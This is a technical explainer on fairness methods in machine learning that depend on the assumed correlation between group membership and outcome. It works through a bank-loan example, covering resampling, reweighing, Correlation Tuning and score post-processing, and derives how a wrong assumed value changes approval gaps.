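# Fairness methods that assume a correlation between group and outcome: what happens when the assumed value is wrong

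## Correlation between group and outcome, and why fairness methods depend on it

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of machine learning that studies how predictive models treat different groups of people, such as men and women, and how to make that treatment more equal. Many of its methods depend on the correlation between group membership and the outcome the model predicts, such as how much more often members of one group repay a loan. Some methods require the user to supply this figure, and others take it implicitly from the training data. Either way, the figure can be wrong by the time the model makes decisions about people, and the method then corrects too much or too little.

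Suppose a bank has a set of features x for each loan applicant (income, debts, years in the job) and wants to predict an outcome y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default. Each applicant belongs to group A (z = 1) or group B (z = 0). A model predicts ŷ from x, and the bank approves every applicant for whom ŷ = 1. Real problems often have more groups and finer outcomes, but much of the theory covers only this binary case. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) also uses the binary case, and its experiments are the most direct evidence of what happens when the assumed correlation is wrong.

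The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive, Pr(y = 1 | z). Recorded outcomes can differ from true ones. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) give the example of postpartum depression: clinics screen mothers from minority groups less often, so their recorded rate may be lower than the true one.

### Two definitions of fairness and three places to intervene

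Demographic parity requires that all groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. For the bank, this means approving the same share of group A as of group B, whatever their repayment records. Equalized odds requires that both groups have the same true positive rate (the share approved among people who would repay) and the same false positive rate (the share approved among people who would default).

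The choice between demographic parity and equalized odds depends on how far one trusts the outcomes in the data. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide from the makers of an open-source fairness toolkit, recommends considering demographic parity when the data contain known biases. A résumé screen trained on the choices of managers who preferred men would be such a case. The guide suggests equalized odds when the historical data are free of such bias and true positives and false positives matter about equally. Demographic parity can also be the wrong goal. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, as Ionescu and colleagues point out, so a diagnostic model should not flag both sexes equally often.

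Methods for reaching either goal intervene at different points. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving some records more weight than others. In-processing changes the training procedure, for instance by adding a penalty for unfairness to the quantity training minimises. Post-processing adjusts the model's outputs after training, often by setting a separate approval threshold for each group.

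### Measuring the correlation

The usual measure of how two quantities move together is Pearson's correlation coefficient, their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. When y and z are both binary, four shares are enough to compute it. Write s₁₁ for the share of all people with y = 1 and z = 1, s₁₀ for the share with y = 1 and z = 0, and likewise s₀₁ and s₀₀ for those with y = 0. Then:

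ρ = (s₁₁ · s₀₀ − s₁₀ · s₀₁) / √[Pr(z=1) · Pr(z=0) · Pr(y=1) · Pr(y=0)]

Roh and colleagues use a simpler quantity in their method, the correlation constant c, which is the base rate of one group minus the base rate of the other:

c = Pr(y=1 | z=1) − Pr(y=1 | z=0)

The two are closely related. Write p₁ and p₀ for the two base rates, so that s₁₁ = p₁ · Pr(z=1), s₀₁ = (1 − p₁) · Pr(z=1), and so on for the other two shares. The numerator of ρ is then

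Pr(z=1) · Pr(z=0) · [p₁(1 − p₀) − p₀(1 − p₁)] = Pr(z=1) · Pr(z=0) · (p₁ − p₀),

and dividing by the denominator gives

ρ = c · √[Pr(z=1) · Pr(z=0) / (Pr(y=1) · Pr(y=0))].

Everything under the root is a marginal, meaning a group size or an overall rate of positive or negative outcomes. When the marginals are fixed, the root is constant and ρ is proportional to c. If the groups are equal in size and half of all outcomes are positive, the root equals 1, so ρ equals c.

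### The running example

Suppose the bank trains its model on 1,000 past applicants, 500 from each group, and half of the 1,000 repaid. By the time the bank uses the model, the two groups' repayment rates have become more similar.

| | Training data: repaid | Training data: defaulted | Base rate | In use: would repay | In use: would default | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 340 | 160 | 0.68 | 304 | 196 | 0.608 |
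| Group B | 160 | 340 | 0.32 | 196 | 304 | 0.392 |
| Difference (c) | | | 0.36 | | | 0.216 |

In the training data, c is 0.36. Where the bank uses the model, c is 0.216, or 60% of the training value. The example follows Roh and colleagues, who use artificial training data with a c of 0.3591 and set the true value at 60% of that when they test wrong guesses.

A model that predicted every repayment correctly would satisfy equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups. It would fail demographic parity, because on the training data it would approve 68% of group A and 32% of group B, a gap of 36 points, which is c. To approve half of each group instead, the bank would have to turn down at least 90 people in group A who would repay and approve at least 90 in group B who would default, for a total of at least 180 mistakes per 1,000 applicants. At the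 true value of c, the minimum is 108. So c measures the gap that a method for demographic parity has to close. Building on earlier work by Menon and Williamson, Roh and colleagues show more generally that, with the marginals fixed, a higher correlation makes the trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity worse.

### The training value, the true value and the assumed value

The training value is c in the training data (0.36 for the bank), and the true value is c where the model is used (0.216). The assumed value is the c that the bank gives to its fairness method. If the bank checked a sample of recent loans, it might arrive at 0.25, an error of 0.034. Roh and colleagues propose a method that takes an assumed value and resamples the training data to match it.

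Most in-processing methods have no place to enter c, but they still assume a value for it. A typical method measures the approval gap on the training records and adjusts the model until that gap closes. The size of the adjustment depends on the base rates in those records, 0.68 and 0.32. The procedure doesn't use 0.608 and 0.392, so the bank has in effect assumed that c is 0.36, an error of 0.144. Post-processing has the same problem when the bank chooses its approval thresholds using last year's applicants.

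Roh and colleagues use a small drawing to illustrate what happens when the correlation changes. In the training data, one group has more positive outcomes than the other, and a classifier makes some mistakes in order to reach exact demographic parity. In the new data, both groups have the same share of positive outcomes. The same classifier now gives the groups different rates of positive predictions, so it no longer satisfies demographic parity, and it still makes mistakes.

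A fair in-processing method trained on the uncorrected data is therefore the natural baseline for a correction. It treats the correlation between group and outcome in the training data as the true one, and a bank that knew nothing about the new applicants would probably end up using it.

Reweighting, a popular pre-processing method by Kamiran and Calders, also has no setting for c, but it produces a different value, zero. It weights each record by the share that its combination of group and outcome would have if the two were independent, divided by the combination's actual share. In the bank's training data, each combination would make up 25% under independence. Group A's repaid loans actually make up 34%, so each gets a weight of 0.74, while each repaid loan in group B gets 1.56. In the weighted data both base rates are 0.5, so c is zero no matter how much the base rates differ among real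 applicants.

### How a correlation shift differs from other shifts

A correlation shift is a difference between the training value of c and the true value. It is one of several ways new data can differ from old. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey of the field, calls it dependence shift and lists it with the others.

| Shift | What changes | In the bank's case |
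|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of the features, Pr(x) | Applicants have higher incomes than before |
| Label shift | The overall rate of positive outcomes, Pr(y) | More people repay in both groups |
| Demographic shift | The sizes of the groups, Pr(z) | More applicants come from group A |
| Correlation shift | The link between outcome and group, Pr(y given z) | The groups' repayment rates move closer together |

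Label shift is most similar to correlation shift, since both concern how often people repay. If both base rates in the example rise by 10 points, to 0.78 and 0.42, the overall rate changes but c stays at 0.36. Correlation shift requires the two base rates to change by different amounts. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies a broader class of shifts that includes both. It lets each group's base rate change freely, but assumes that the distribution of features stays the same among people with the same group and outcome. Its example is a hospital that trains a risk model on 2019 data, after which a disease becomes more common in one group while its rate in another stays the same. The paper also notes that an economic downturn can raise loan defaults by different amounts in different groups.

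The choice between ρ and c as the measure of correlation matters when there is a demographic shift. If group A grows to 70% of the bank's applicants and both base rates stay the same, ρ falls from 0.36 to about 0.33 by the formula above, because the marginals have changed, while c stays the same. Roh and colleagues formally define a correlation shift as any change in ρ, but their method uses c and allows the marginals to change somewhat. For the approval gap, c is the better guide. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) give the example of a model that makes positive predictions for 80% of one group and 40% of the other. As the second group's share of the population grows from 0% to 100%, the overall rate of positive predictions falls from 80% to 40%, but the gap between the groups stays at 40 points.

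These shifts tend to occur together. A recession, for example, changes incomes, repayment rates and probably the mix of people who apply. Distinguishing them is still useful because a method that corrects for one may not correct for another.

### Two ways to report unfairness

Fairness papers measure unfairness in two ways, which give different numbers for the same model. Asiaee and Aryan report the gap, which is the absolute difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. Roh and colleagues report the largest deviation, which is the largest absolute difference between any group's rate and the overall rate. The toolkit Fairlearn offers both, as "between_groups" and "to_overall".

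With two groups, the overall rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by group size, so each group's distance from it equals the gap times the other group's share of the population. The largest deviation is therefore the gap times the larger group's share. If the groups are equal in size, this is half the gap, so approval rates of 54% and 46% give a gap of 0.08 and a largest deviation of 0.04. If one group makes up 80% of the population, the same rates give a largest deviation of 0.064.

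Equalized odds compares groups within one outcome at a time, where the groups may differ in size. Although the bank's two groups are the same size overall, 68% of its past applicants who repaid belong to group A, so the largest deviation is 0.68 times the difference in true positive rates. A reader who compares numbers across papers without checking which measure each one uses can easily misjudge a result by a factor of up to two.

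### Two senses in which a gain can reverse

If a bank corrects for a correlation shift using the wrong value of c, the result may be less fair than the uncorrected baseline, or the disadvantage may pass to the other group. Either can happen without the other, as some hypothetical approval rates show. In this example, the baseline favours group B because it compensates for a difference of 36 points when only 21.6 remain.

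| Model | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Largest deviation | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected baseline | 46% | 54% | 0.08 | 0.04 | |
| Correction 1 | 44% | 56% | 0.12 | 0.06 | Less fair than the baseline |
| Correction 2 | 52% | 48% | 0.04 | 0.02 | Disadvantage passes to group B |
| Correction 3 | 55% | 45% | 0.10 | 0.05 | Both |

Correction 2 reduces unfairness by either measure, and many people would accept it, but it moves the disadvantage from group A to group B. Neither measure shows this because both discard the sign of the difference. Roh and colleagues also publish absolute differences, so their figures can reveal the first kind of reversal but not the second. Ionescu and colleagues write demographic parity as a signed difference, the rate of group A minus the rate of group B, so the sign shows which group has the higher rate.

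Even a signed gap doesn't show how the groups came closer together. When Ionescu and colleagues tested reweighting on 3,000 simulated datasets with accurate outcomes, it narrowed the gaps between groups, partly by making predictions worse for the group with the higher base rate. Where that group was also a minority, the share of its positive cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, which accounted for roughly three quarters of the apparent reduction in the miss-rate gap. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Finding out whom a correction helped therefore requires comparing each group's rates before and after it.

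Corrections can also push in the wrong direction on real records. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applied six corrections to a model that predicts which students will finish their programmes, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. Two of the corrections favoured groups that were already ahead. This happened because the code classified groups as disadvantaged based on their size, not because of a wrong correlation.

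## How methods use the assumed value

Some methods let a bank that knows its applicants have changed use the new figures to resample its training data or adjust the model's scores. Other methods set the correlation c to zero regardless of what the bank knows.

### Resampling to a stated value

The method of Roh and colleagues starts from a range for c, from α to β. The user can supply the range or estimate it from a sample of new people whose groups and outcomes are recorded. To estimate it, the method takes the difference between the groups' shares of positive outcomes in the sample and adds a margin of error on each side, which shrinks as the sample grows. A user who is sure of a single value sets both α and β to it.

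The method then works out how many records of each kind the new training set should contain. There are four kinds, or cells: repaid and defaulted loans in each group. Write s₁₁, s₁₀, s₀₁ and s₀₀ for their shares in the training data, as before, and t₁₁, t₁₀, t₀₁ and t₀₀ for the new shares. The method looks for the new shares that minimise

(t₁₁ − s₁₁)² + (t₁₀ − s₁₀)² + (t₀₁ − s₀₁)² + (t₀₀ − s₀₀)²

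subject to these conditions:

- α ≤ t₁₁ / (t₁₁ + t₀₁) − t₁₀ / (t₁₀ + t₀₀) ≤ β
- |(t₁₁ + t₁₀) − Pr(y=1)| ≤ γ_y
- |(t₁₁ + t₀₁) − Pr(z=1)| ≤ γ_z
- the new shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

Minimising the objective keeps the new data close to the old, so little information is lost. The first condition requires c to be within the range. The next two limit changes in the overall positive rate and the group sizes to the tolerances γ_y and γ_z. Roh and colleagues set both to 0.1, so a group that makes up half of the training data could make up anywhere from 40% to 60% of the new data.

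If the training value lies between α and β, the original shares already meet every condition. Keeping them gives a squared change of zero, the minimum, so every record gets a weight of 1 and the correction changes nothing. If the whole range lies below the training value, the solution is at the upper end of the range. For the bank, with the marginals fixed, the squared change is (0.36 − c)² / 4, which is smallest for the permitted c nearest to 0.36. A bank that enters a range of 0.15 to 0.28 therefore gets data with a c of 0.28, even if its best guess was the middle of that range.

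The condition on c makes the problem hard to solve reliably. Solvers do best on convex problems, where any mixture of two valid solutions is also valid. This problem isn't convex, because mixing two datasets with the same c can produce a different c. For example, suppose 80% of one set of applicants belong to group A and 80% of each group repay, while in a second set both figures are 20%. In both sets, c is zero. Merged in equal parts, they give exactly the bank's training data, with base rates of 0.68 and 0.32 and a c of 0.36. Tolerances of 0.1 rule out changes that large, but smaller changes can still alter c. With 60% and 40% in place of 80% and 20%, the merged data have a c of 0.04.

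Multiplying out the fractions shows the same thing in algebra. The lower bound on c becomes

t₁₁ · t₀₀ − t₁₀ · t₀₁ ≥ α · (t₁₁ + t₀₁) · (t₁₀ + t₀₀),

which contains products of the unknowns. Roh and colleagues handle these with a semidefinite relaxation, a standard technique for such problems. They put the four new shares in a vector x and introduce a 4 × 4 matrix X whose entries stand for the products of pairs of shares. In terms of X and x, the bounds on c and the squared change are all linear. The only nonconvex part left is the requirement that X really contain those products, X = xxᵀ. The relaxation replaces this with a weaker requirement, that X − xxᵀ be positive semidefinite, which is roughly the matrix version of "not negative". The problem is then convex. An ordinary solver can find its optimum, and x gives the new shares.

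The relaxed problem allows more solutions than the original, so its answer could fall outside the range. On the artificial data it missed the target only slightly. The resampled data had a c of 0.1796 for a target of 0.1800, and 0.0359 for a target of 0.0360. A bank that fixes both marginals and enters one exact value of c doesn't need the solver, because only one set of shares meets those conditions.

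Each record's weight is its cell's new share divided by the cell's old share. The method uses these weights to draw a new training set at random. Because all records in a cell have the same weight, the mix of incomes and debts among group A's defaulters, for example, stays the same apart from random variation. The method does not model changes in the features themselves. Roh and colleagues say it works best when the features don't shift, though they don't strictly require this.

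An optional step allows unequal weights within a cell. It splits each cell in two by some feature, for example at the median income, and tries different ways of dividing the cell's weight between the halves. It then uses the division that keeps the new data closest to the old by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution must move to become another. The cell totals and c stay the same.

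Group and outcome are still correlated in the resampled data, by design. At the true value, group A repays more often by 21.6 points, and a model trained on these data without further correction would probably approve it more often too. The method then uses an existing in-processing algorithm to close the gap. Roh and colleagues use three such algorithms. Fairness Constraints adds a penalty for unfairness to the training objective. Adversarial Debiasing trains a second model as a fairness discriminator and uses it to make the classifier's predictions fairer. FairBatch adjusts the share of each group in the small batches of records used in training.

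The bank's weights with the marginals fixed are as follows. The value 0.036 is 10% of the training value, the lowest wrong guess that Roh and colleagues tried.

| Assumed c | Base rates after resampling (A, B) | Weight of A's repaid and B's defaulted loans | Weight of A's defaulted and B's repaid loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (training value) | 0.68, 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.216 (true value) | 0.608, 0.392 | 0.89 | 1.23 |
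| 0.036 (wrong value) | 0.518, 0.482 | 0.76 | 1.51 |
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.56 |

With the true value, the first weight is 0.304 / 0.34 and the second is 0.196 / 0.16. With the wrong value, they are 0.259 / 0.34 and 0.241 / 0.16.

A wrong value causes harm through the in-processing step. If the bank enters 0.036, the algorithm learns to compensate for a difference of 3.6 points, but the real applicants differ by 21.6 points. The correction is too small, and group A will tend to get more approvals. Leaving c at 0.36 favours group B instead, as in the uncorrected baseline. The method can also raise c if the bank expects the difference between the groups to grow. For an assumed value of 0.5, the weights in the last two columns would be 1.10 and 0.78.

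### Methods that aim for zero

The last row of the table gives the weights of reweighing (also spelled reweighting), which the previous section introduced. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) define the discrimination in a dataset as the base rate of the favoured group minus that of the deprived group, which is c, and set out to remove it. In symbols, the weight of a record with outcome y and group z is

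weight(y, z) = Pr(y) · Pr(z) / Pr(y, z).

Their example has ten job applicants. Four of the five men and two of the five women were accepted, so c is 0.4. The formula gives each accepted woman a weight of 1.5, each rejected woman 0.67, each accepted man 0.75, and the only rejected man 2. The weighted acceptance rate is then 0.6 in both groups, the same as the overall rate. The method of Roh and colleagues would give the same weights with α and β set to zero and no tolerance on the marginals.

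Reweighing reduces the difference in base rates between groups to zero, whatever its initial size. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025), a benchmark of pre-processing methods, applied reweighing to three datasets that fairness researchers often use. The base rates initially differed by 19.5 points in the Adult census data, 13.5 in the COMPAS data on reoffending and 7.5 in the German Credit data. After reweighing, the difference was 0.000 in all three.

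Kamiran and Calders also describe a more intrusive method, massaging, which changes recorded outcomes. In the bank's data, it would mark 90 of group A's repaid loans as defaults and 90 of group B's defaults as repaid. It uses a ranking model to choose borderline cases, so that the changes reduce accuracy as little as possible.

A more recent method changes the recorded group instead. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, propose Correlation Tuning, which uses the phi coefficient. For two binary variables phi is the same as Pearson's ρ, so it is zero exactly when c is zero. The basic version picks records at random from the privileged group's favourable outcomes and relabels them as members of the other group. Write n for the number of records in a cell, with A as the privileged group. After k records have moved, phi is zero when

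(n(A, repaid) − k) · n(B, defaulted) = n(A, defaulted) · (n(B, repaid) + k),

so that

k = [n(A, repaid) · n(B, defaulted) − n(A, defaulted) · n(B, repaid)] / [n(A, defaulted) + n(B, defaulted)].

For the bank, k is (340 · 340 − 160 · 160) / 500 = 180, so more than half of group A's 340 repaid loans would be recorded as group B's. Both base rates become 0.5, but group A shrinks from 500 records to 320, a change well beyond the tolerance that Roh and colleagues use.

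Correlation Tuning leaves features and outcomes unchanged, so it can only affect models that take group membership as an input, or training procedures that use it in some other way. The bank's model predicts from income, debts and years in the job, so ordinary training on the relabelled data would produce the same model as before.

Even when a model takes the group as an input, other features may carry information about the group, and the model can go on favouring group A after phi has reached zero. Xiao and colleagues therefore offer a second version that lets phi depart from zero to offset this. It searches for the share of records to relabel that minimises the sum of five terms: one minus the accuracy, one minus the F1 score (another measure of predictive performance), and three measures of unfairness. None of these terms estimates the base rates of future applicants, so the resulting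 phi is a setting that worked well in the search, not a forecast of c.

Some methods allow a small distance from zero. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes FairWASP, which looks for whole-number weights that keep the data as close as possible to the original in Wasserstein distance. A setting ε controls how strictly the reweighted data must satisfy demographic parity. Unlike the range from α to β, ε is a tolerance around a fixed target, so users can't set it to reflect a belief that the true c is about 0.2.

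### Zero as a goal and zero as an assumption

A decision-maker can set c to zero to express either a goal or what they believe about the people the model will be used on, and only the belief can be factually wrong.

Kamiran and Calders give examples of both. In one, family support helps some borrowers keep up their mortgage payments after losing a job. The bank can't observe this support, but it is correlated with ethnicity, so using ethnicity would improve the bank's predictions. The difference in risk is real, but using ethnicity as a stand-in is still illegal. They also cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, although male drivers have more accidents. In these cases, zero is a rule about decisions. Learning that the base rates differ by 21.6 points wouldn't refute the rule, though it would help to show what is lost by following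 it.

In another of their examples, researchers survey hospitals in different regions, each judging whether patients are anxious. The researcher around Eindhoven is quicker than the others to record anxiety. Removing the correlation between region and anxiety makes sense if one believes the difference comes from the researchers and the patients are much alike. If patients in Eindhoven really are more anxious, the correction removes a true difference and the model will miss cases there.

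Whether reweighing helps or harms depends on how accurately the data record the outcome. In Ionescu and colleagues' postpartum depression example, if minority mothers truly have the condition more often and clinics record it accurately, reweighing lowers their predicted risk and the model misses more cases. If unequal screening hides their cases, reweighing may partly repair the data. Even then, the true correlation is unlikely to be exactly zero, since under-recording can hide a difference of any size in either direction.

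Xiao and colleagues write that the correlation in a dataset may reflect real-world patterns, historical bias or accidents of sampling, but the basic version of Correlation Tuning uses the same target, zero, for all of them. Zero may be a fair guess at the true correlation when the one in the data comes from biased records, but it is defensible only as a goal when the data reflect a real pattern.

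People can easily make the factual assumption without meaning to. Ionescu and colleagues point out that people often use reweighing to reduce differences in error rates, although the method implicitly enforces demographic parity. Someone who only wants clinics to miss the same share of cases in each group has no normative reason to set c to zero, so they have to justify zero as the factually correct value.

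It can also happen to someone who does want demographic parity. Suppose the bank reweighs its data and then runs an in-processing algorithm on the reweighed data, a combination that Roh and colleagues use as a baseline. The algorithm equalises approval rates in a population where both groups repay equally often. The real applicants' repayment rates differ by 21.6 percentage points, so the assumed value is off by 0.216, compared with 0.144 for the uncorrected training data. Wanting equal approval rates among its applicants gives the bank no reason to believe that they repay at equal rates.

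Reweighing alone is harder to classify. Kamiran and Calders reason that a classifier trained on data without discrimination will probably discriminate less, and they test it on unmodified data. But the features of the two groups can still differ. If group A has higher incomes and income predicts repayment, a model trained on reweighed data may still approve group A more often. So a c of zero in the training data, even when treated as a goal, is a means to equal approval rates and doesn't guarantee them.

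### Adjusting scores with estimated base rates

Post-processing can use new information without retraining the model. Asiaee and Aryan propose TAP-GPPS (target-aware post-processing under group-conditional prior probability shift), which needs the features and groups of new applicants but not their outcomes. For a bank, this is an advantage over the sample that Roh and colleagues use to estimate c, because the bank may wait years to learn whether a loan is repaid and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

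The algorithm starts with a model that scores each applicant by estimated probability of repayment. The scores should be calibrated, so that about 70% of past applicants with a score of 0.7 repaid. The algorithm then estimates each group's new base rate in one of two ways. Both assume that the distribution of features stays the same among applicants with the same group and outcome.

Expectation–maximisation starts from the old base rate, corrects the scores for it, takes the average corrected score as the new base rate, and repeats until the figure settles. Black-box shift estimation uses the model's known error rates:

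base rate = (approval rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Suppose the model approves 80% of the people in group A who would repay and 20% of those who would default. If it approves 56.5% of group A's new applicants, the estimated base rate is (0.565 − 0.2) / 0.6, or about 0.608. The estimate is more sensitive to measurement error when the model is weaker. With rates of 60% and 40%, each percentage point of error in the measured approval rate causes five points of error in the estimated base rate.

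The algorithm never computes c, but the two estimated base rates imply a value for it. The estimates also contain information that c does not. If both are 10 points too high, the implied c is right, but the scores of both groups are still wrong.

The next step corrects the scores by Bayes' rule. Write π for a group's base rate in the training data and π′ for the new estimate, and let

w₁ = π′ / π and w₀ = (1 − π′) / (1 − π).

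An applicant whose old score was p gets the new score

p′ = w₁ · p / [w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) · p].

This multiplies the odds of repayment by w₁ / w₀. For group A, w₁ is 0.608 / 0.68 = 0.89 and w₀ is 0.392 / 0.32 = 1.23. For group B, w₁ is 1.23 and w₀ is 0.89. These are the same weights as in the resampling table because, when group sizes are fixed, a cell's share changes only if the base rate changes. Roh and colleagues apply the weights to the training records, and Asiaee and Aryan apply them to the finished scores.

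An applicant from group A with an old score of 0.60 now gets 0.52, and one from group B with the same old score gets 0.67. If the bank had used the base rates for the wrong c, 0.036, the scores would have been 0.43 and 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone, the applicant from group A would then have been denied the loan.

TAP-GPPS doesn't use a common cut-off, however. It picks a target approval rate, say 50%, and finds a separate threshold for each group that approves that share of the group's new applicants. Raising a threshold can never increase approvals, so the algorithm can find the right one by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval in which the threshold must lie. It does this for a series of target rates. Among those that keep the gap between the groups below a chosen tolerance, it selects the one with the lowest estimated error:

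sum over groups of Pr(group) · [π′ · (1 − true positive rate) + (1 − π′) · false positive rate].

A bank can count how many applicants pass a threshold without knowing who would repay, so demographic parity depends much less on the base-rate estimates here than in the resampling method. Bayes' correction multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same number, which preserves the order of their scores. For a given target rate, the bank therefore approves the same people in each group whether its base-rate estimate is good, bad or missing. Asiaee and Aryan also tested a version without the correction, and its gap was only slightly larger, at 0.023 compared with 0.020.

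The protection depends on counting actual approvals. One could instead calculate each group's approval rate from its estimated base rate and the model's past error rates, and Asiaee and Aryan analyse an estimate of this kind in their error bound. The error in the approval rate is then the error in the base rate multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates.

Wrong base rates still affect which target rate the algorithm selects, because it uses them to estimate error. A bank that overestimates repayment in both groups may approve too many people in both while still satisfying demographic parity. The corrected scores would also mislead anyone who used them as probabilities, for instance to set interest rates.

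Separate thresholds also have drawbacks, because the bank must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision and hold the two groups to different standards. Kamiran and Calders avoid this in their own methods, which use the group only during training. They warn that using it at prediction time can lead to "reverse discrimination", a problem for anyone legally accountable for the decisions.

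## What theory predicts about the size of the harm

For demographic parity, we can calculate the approval gap that a wrong value of c will cause if we assume, as Asiaee and Aryan do, that the features keep the same distribution among people with the same outcome and group. A given model then approves the same share of each group's future repayers as of its past repayers, and likewise for defaulters, so each group's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) stay the same.

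### From a wrong value to an approval gap

With those two rates constant, a group's approval rate depends only on its base rate π:

approval rate = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR.

Write J for the classifier's separation, TPR − FPR. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that approves repayers and defaulters equally often. The formula becomes

approval rate = FPR + π · J,

so each extra point on the base rate adds J points to the approval rate.

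Suppose J is the same in both groups, although the groups' true and false positive rates may differ. Subtracting group B's approval rate from group A's gives

gap = (FPR_A − FPR_B) + J · c.

A method for demographic parity looks for a classifier with no gap at the assumed value of c, which means that FPR_A − FPR_B = −J · c_assumed. At the true value, the same classifier has

gap = J · (c_true − c_assumed).

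This result follows directly from Asiaee and Aryan's formula, though they don't state it. A positive gap means group A benefits by getting more approvals, and a negative gap means group B does.

Suppose J is 0.65 and a bank trains a model on its uncorrected data until the model approves exactly half of each group in that data. The model then has to be stricter with group A, approving 70.8% of its repayers and 5.8% of its defaulters, than with group B, where it approves 94.2% and 29.2%. Among the real applicants, whose base rates are 0.608 in group A and 0.392 in group B, it approves 45.3% of group A and 54.7% of group B. The gap, A minus B, is −0.094, which is 0.65 times the error of −0.144.

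| Assumed c | Share of training value | Gap | Group with more approvals | Compared with uncorrected baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 100% | −0.094 | B | Same |
| 0.288 | 80% | −0.047 | B | Fairer |
| 0.216 (true value) | 60% | 0 | Neither | Fairer |
| 0.144 | 40% | 0.047 | A | Fairer |
| 0.072 | 20% | 0.094 | A | Equally unfair |
| 0.036 | 10% | 0.117 | A | Less fair |
| 0 | 0% | 0.140 | A | Less fair |

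Roh and colleagues report the largest deviation, which would be half of each gap. Group B becomes the disadvantaged group when the assumed value drops below 0.216, but the correction still reduces unfairness until the value falls to 0.072.

### The break-even error

If J is the same with and without the correction, it cancels out of the comparison. The correction then helps only if the assumed value is closer to the truth than the training value is. For the bank, the training value is off by 0.144, so any assumed value between 0.072 and 0.36 is an improvement. Roh and colleagues ran experiments with wrong values of c that can be used to check this prediction.

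The break-even error is thus as large as the shift itself, so a small shift leaves little room for error. Suppose the bank estimates c from 1,000 recent loans, half from each group. The standard error is about 0.03, which is small enough for a shift of 0.144. But if c had only fallen from 0.36 to 0.34, the break-even error would be 0.02. The estimate would miss by more than that about half the time, and the bank would do as well not to adjust its data. With 100 loans, the standard error is about 0.1, and even the larger shift would leave the bank worse off roughly one time in seven.

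The rule also applies to a bank that reweighs its data to make c zero and then enforces demographic parity on the reweighed data. Reweighing helps only if the true c is less than half the training value, because only then is zero closer to the truth. Here the true value is 0.216 and half the training value is 0.18, so reweighing first makes the outcome less fair, widening the gap from 0.094 to 0.140.

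### Why a more accurate model tolerates less error

A correction usually changes J as well. It then helps only if

|c_true − c_assumed| < (J_baseline / J_corrected) · |c_true − c_training|.

If J rises from 0.65 to 0.75, the break-even error shrinks from 0.144 to 0.125, and the lowest useful value of c rises from 0.072 to 0.091, which is 25% of the training value. The corrected model then separates repayers from defaulters more accurately, so an error in the bank's assumed difference in base rates has a larger effect on approval rates.

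J is likely to rise when the assumed value is lower than the training value. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved that under demographic parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. As in the earlier bank example, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and its approval rate. Demographic parity gives both groups the same approval rate, so these two differences must add up to at least the difference between the base rates.

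A method that assumes a small c therefore has to give up less accuracy. For two groups of equal size, with half of all outcomes positive, the highest J that both groups can share under exact parity is 1 / (1 + c). The best possible model reaches this maximum at an approval rate of 50%, by approving only repayers in group A and rejecting only defaulters in group B. The maximum is 0.74 at the training value of 0.36, but 0.97 at an assumed value of 0.036.

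For a model that always reached the ceiling, the lowest useful value of c would be about 0.100, or 28% of the training value, compared with 20% under the simple rule. Underestimates would also do more harm than overestimates. A guess that was 0.1 too low would produce a gap of 0.090, compared with 0.076 for a guess that was 0.1 too high. Real models fall short of the ceiling, and how much their J changes depends on the data and the training algorithm.

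### The correlation and the cost in accuracy

Roh and colleagues claim that a higher correlation worsens the trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity. They base this claim on a quantity called alignment, which they define as the share of group A with a positive outcome plus the share of group B with a negative one. Alignment equals 1 + c, so it rises with the correlation.

Menon and Williamson's *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), which they build on, uses a finer notion of alignment. For each person, it compares the probability of a positive outcome with the probability of belonging to the group, both given the person's features. The most accurate classifier for a given level of parity sets a higher threshold for applicants whose features suggest they belong to the group with more approvals. The loss of accuracy depends on how many decisions this reverses and how clear-cut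 those decisions were.

A fairness constraint can therefore reduce accuracy by very different amounts in two populations with the same c. Suppose Bank X and Bank Y both have base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and their unconstrained models approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B. To approve half of each group, both banks have to reverse the decision for a tenth of each group. Bank X can tell from its features exactly who will repay, so every reversal is a mistake and accuracy falls by 10 points. At Bank Y, the borderline applicants in group A have a 55% chance of repaying and those in group B a 45% chance, so accuracy falls by only 1 point. The corollary of Roh and colleagues is therefore best read as a tendency. However, c does fix the minimum total error, which matters most for models that are already close to perfect.

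Zhao and Gordon's experiment fits this reading. They trained a neural network to predict high incomes from US census records, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. They also added an adversary of adjustable strength to make the groups harder to tell apart.

| Strength of the adversary | Gap in positive predictions | Sum of the groups' error rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 |
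| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 |

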